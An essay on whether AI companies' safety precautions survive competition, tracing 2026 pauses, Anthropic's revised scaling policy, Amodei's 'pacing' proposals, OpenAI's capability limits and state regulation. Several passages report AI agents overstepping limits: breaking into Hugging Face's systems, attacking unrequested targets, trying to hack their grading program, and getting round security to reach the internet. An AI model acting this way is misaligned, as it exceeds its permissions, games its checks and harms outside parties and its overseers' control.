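The numbers are invented, so we can't use them to determine which case real companies are in. To find out, we have to look at what companies did when a precaution became expensive.

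### Two public calls to stop

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre helped to found, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. To address the race argument, the institute called for a pause that included all the main developers and that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose one if the developers did not agree quickly. No leading company paused. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, founded the AI company xAI in the same month.

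Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because developers would not have known what to do with the time. Models then could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant extent, so studying them to prevent such behaviour was, he writes, like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He considers today's models far more useful to study, which agrees with Bostrom's view that safety research goes fastest once researchers have the real system.

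He has a point about laboratory research, but governments could have used the time too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he complains in the same essay that "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly". Legislators who had started in 2023 would have had three more years to pass them.

In October 2025 the institute published a much shorter statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence that would not be lifted before there was broad scientific agreement that the work could be done safely and strong public support for it. The statement specifies who would have to be convinced, which advocates of waiting often leave out, but not how to measure agreement or support. It had no more legal force than the letter. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have since proposed a law to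 permanently ban superintelligent AI, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-known promise by an AI developer to stop under stated conditions is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The policy borrowed safety levels from biology laboratories. Anthropic had to add stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous, and to wait if those safeguards weren't ready.

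The policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third safety level to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. But Anthropic still released the model with added safeguards, which was a much smaller sacrifice than stopping.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, weakened the promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap for making them safer.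 Its announcement (Anthropic, 2026) calls the policy a "voluntary framework".

Anthropic made the change because of the race argument, which is that a company that stopped while others carried on might lose its influence without making anyone safer. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, so people who read the original promise as unconditional were partly mistaken.

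Still, the new condition greatly weakens the promise to pause. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months is not a significant lead, the promise will hardly ever apply. It is least likely to apply when the race is closest, which is when developers are most tempted to skip precautions.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, gives a mixed verdict. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, and it values the new reports, though they still rely largely on the company's own claims. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The worry is reasonable, because Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, and companies that followed its example in making commitments may also follow it in withdrawing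 them.

By July 2026 the company had reached version 3.4 of the policy. A developer should revise its rules as it learns, but if it can rewrite them whenever it likes, it can drop any commitment it comes to regret.

### The halts of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a model called Mythos Preview to the public because it was too good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Two months later it released a model of the same class, with safeguards against misuse.

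In July, during a test of their hacking abilities, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models shared by developers. Amodei writes that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. He adds that similar but less severe incidents happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Anthropic, the company later disclosed in the prospectus for its public share offering that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests.

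Both companies then stopped some of their work. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted hacking tests by outside evaluators and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

By mid-September, Altman had told OpenAI staff at a meeting that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI soon had to pause again on its own, halting training and testing of its most capable models after one of them got round its security and gained unauthorised access to the internet. At the end of the month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its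 authorised limits in internal tests.

In November Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model. These halts differ in what prompted them:

| Halt | What prompted it | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview, April | The model's hacking ability | Before |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | The attack on Hugging Face | After |
| Anthropic suspends tests and some training, August | Breaches of outside systems | After |
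| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, September | Unauthorised internet access | After |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Results of internal tests | Before |
| Anthropic delays its next model, November | No incident, according to Anthropic | Before |

A company's decision to halt after causing harm is weak evidence that its precautions work. A company whose software has just broken into someone else's computers has to worry about lawsuits, customers and regulators, and would probably stop for a while even if it had no safety policy. A rule that takes effect only after harm is no use for a technology that might kill everyone.

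Two of the three earlier halts involved finished models. A company that withholds a finished model loses sales, but its staff can still use the model to build the next one. In September, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported Musk's similar view that research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new abilities from the public. Withholding a model from customers does little if the main danger is that it escapes control inside the laboratory.

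The halts weaken the race argument in one respect. OpenAI paused part of its training in August and was still one of the two leading companies in September. Evidently a company does not permanently lose its lead by pausing for a few weeks, though it might by pausing for a year.

### Calls to slow down together

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. It links to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter on the same theme. By "pacing" he means giving companies enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders enough time to confirm it, without halting progress. He had changed his mind because of the attack on Hugging Face and because AI had begun to speed up the development of AI. This process becomes full "recursive self-improvement" when a model builds its successor without human help.

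Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with the access of an employee, to check that it does what it claims.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which does not slow anyone down but could make the others possible. In the two-firm example, there is a range in which firms will be careful if each can see that the other is, and embedded evaluators are a way to let them see it.

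The second step is legally difficult because companies that agree to hold back their products may be breaking competition law, which exists to prevent such agreements. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would need the government's support.

Altman agreed that the industry should control the pace of frontier development and said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not. According to Freedom Bunker, he told the other companies to police themselves and said they needed neither anyone's permission nor a cartel to do it. Companies can take inexpensive precautions on their own, but his argument does not address the problem Amodei was trying to solve, that a company that takes expensive precautions alone may put itself at a disadvantage.

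Governments were less receptive, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and later that month said that the United States would not put on the brakes. A Chinese state newspaper, the *Global Times*, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The newspaper had some reason to say this, since Amodei wanted both countries to slow down but also wanted to keep China behind by denying it advanced chips.

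Other critics objected to the person making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives drive companies towards danger, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares. Karpf also asks why the industry should regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. Amodei would partly agree, because he also wants laws.

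On 21 September OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which called for shared international standards and common rules for reporting incidents. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. The companies also kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and OpenAI released a new model minutes later. An Anthropic manager told CNBC that the company had "called for pacing, not pausing".

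### Anthropic's six-week delay

The halt Amodei announced on 30 November is the most interesting, because Anthropic says no accident prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends the company's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top". The idea is that Anthropic adopts a precaution, talented people join because of it, and other companies copy it to compete for staff. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

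Anthropic's new measures went further than any it had taken before. It postponed the main training of its next model from November until at least January to improve the model's security and alignment. It also paused public releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. Staff must now wait 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier for research on more capable models (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). More than 100 employees are moving to safety work (Constantin, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026).

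Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", and for a company three months ahead of its nearest rival, it would be half the lead. But the delay is small compared with how much Anthropic's progress has sped up. Freedom Bunker reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found Anthropic improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, what used to be a year's progress takes six months, or seven and a half with a six-week stop.

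Some critics think the delay was public relations, and one accused Anthropic of presenting a missed schedule as moral restraint. The company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, saying it needed to protect the model from theft. The delay was therefore likely real, since a company can face lawsuits for misleading investors in a prospectus. But the disclosure doesn't show whether Anthropic could have started in November, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is being careful or is simply behind schedule.

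Anthropic imposes a 14-day wait on itself, but Amodei wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long, with a qualified agency able to extend the wait. If he thinks 60 days is the safe minimum, competition is apparently keeping Anthropic below it. He could reply that the 14 days are an experiment and that the longer wait is meant for bigger jumps in ability. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* does say that he presents all of Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

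The critic who accused Anthropic of missing its schedule also suspected that it wanted a legally required wait so that it could catch up with its competitors. Whether a wait would help it catch up depends on how the law is written. If every company has to wait after finishing a model, a company that finishes three months after the leader also starts its wait three months later, and the gap stays the same. If the law applied only to models that advance the frontier, a company that only matched the leader would not have to wait and could catch up.

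### OpenAI's proposed limits

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal on the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, because people might lose control even of a system that shared their aims if they could no longer understand it. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and they ask other developers to make the same commitment.

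This is close to what people who want safety shown first have been asking for, and it comes from a company that once relied mainly on gradual release. OpenAI also gave a reason that fits the race model, saying that it had lost ground to competitors by pausing in September without knowing whether they applied comparable standards. Anews explained in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) that shared standards would let a company take precautions without falling behind.

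The thresholds are hard to measure. OpenAI suggests using several tests, including perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that typically gives the right next word a one in ten chance has a perplexity of about 10, and a better model has a lower one. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published figures. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much more dangerous.

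OpenAI leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

### Voluntary and binding rules

So far, companies have decided for themselves whether to halt and when to resume. Amodei no longer thinks this is enough. A single company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone, so he wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines.

Diario TI describes the law he wants. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release. He prefers thresholds based on a model's abilities to the limits on computing power that Aguirre wants, but he proposes no figures. A developer could not proceed if its model crossed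 a threshold without a matching improvement in safety.

US states have acted before the federal government, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Unlike Anthropic's own policy, this is binding, because the state can sue a company that does not follow its published framework. But each company writes its own framework, and the law does not require an independent audit of compliance. The fine is at most $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. In the two-firm example, a fine deters a firm only if it exceeds what the firm would gain by going fast.

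Companies can also respond to a binding rule by promising less, since they can be fined for breaking an ambitious promise. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate scaling policy "for real". A legislature can prevent companies from weakening their promises by setting the standard itself, but it then needs officials who understand the technology well enough.

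Those officials could make mistakes too. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the regulators who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects such rules to favour large companies that can afford lawyers. Amodei would apply them only to the leading developers, which protects small firms but does not stop the leaders from influencing the rules.

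No American law would bind Chinese companies. Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Thezvi would like him to say whether he would want a stop if those states joined it. If so, he and the people who want a ban disagree mainly about diplomacy. If not, the race is not his main reason for continuing to develop AI, and he should defend his belief that it can be built safely.

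### What would show that precautions bind

The best evidence that precautions hold under competition would be a company obeying a rule it had written beforehand, despite serious harm to its business, while a close competitor carried on. None of the 2026 halts quite meets this standard. Anthropic's delay comes closest, but the company's policy did not require it. OpenAI's September pause was expensive, but it followed a breach.

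Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. With fairly little effort, it could make what it does then better evidence of whether its precautions hold, by publishing its conditions for resuming in advance and letting an outside evaluator decide whether it has met them. A further delay would then be hard to dismiss as a missed schedule, and resuming on time with the conditions unmet would also be informative.

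Whether developers' precautions hold under competition depends a lot on how much evaluators can see. thezvi says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access an employee has, because the companies want to protect trade secrets. Anthropic let METR assess how far AI was speeding up its research, but before publication the company removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Some secrecy is reasonable, but it means that a rival deciding whether to slow down has to trust the evaluators' conclusions without seeing the evidence for them.

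The test of a binding rule is whether a regulator can stop a model that its developer wants to build and has already spent a great deal of money on. If companies always comply with a law, they may be careful, or the law may require only what they would have done anyway. Observers can't tell which until a regulator delays an expensive model over its developer's objections.
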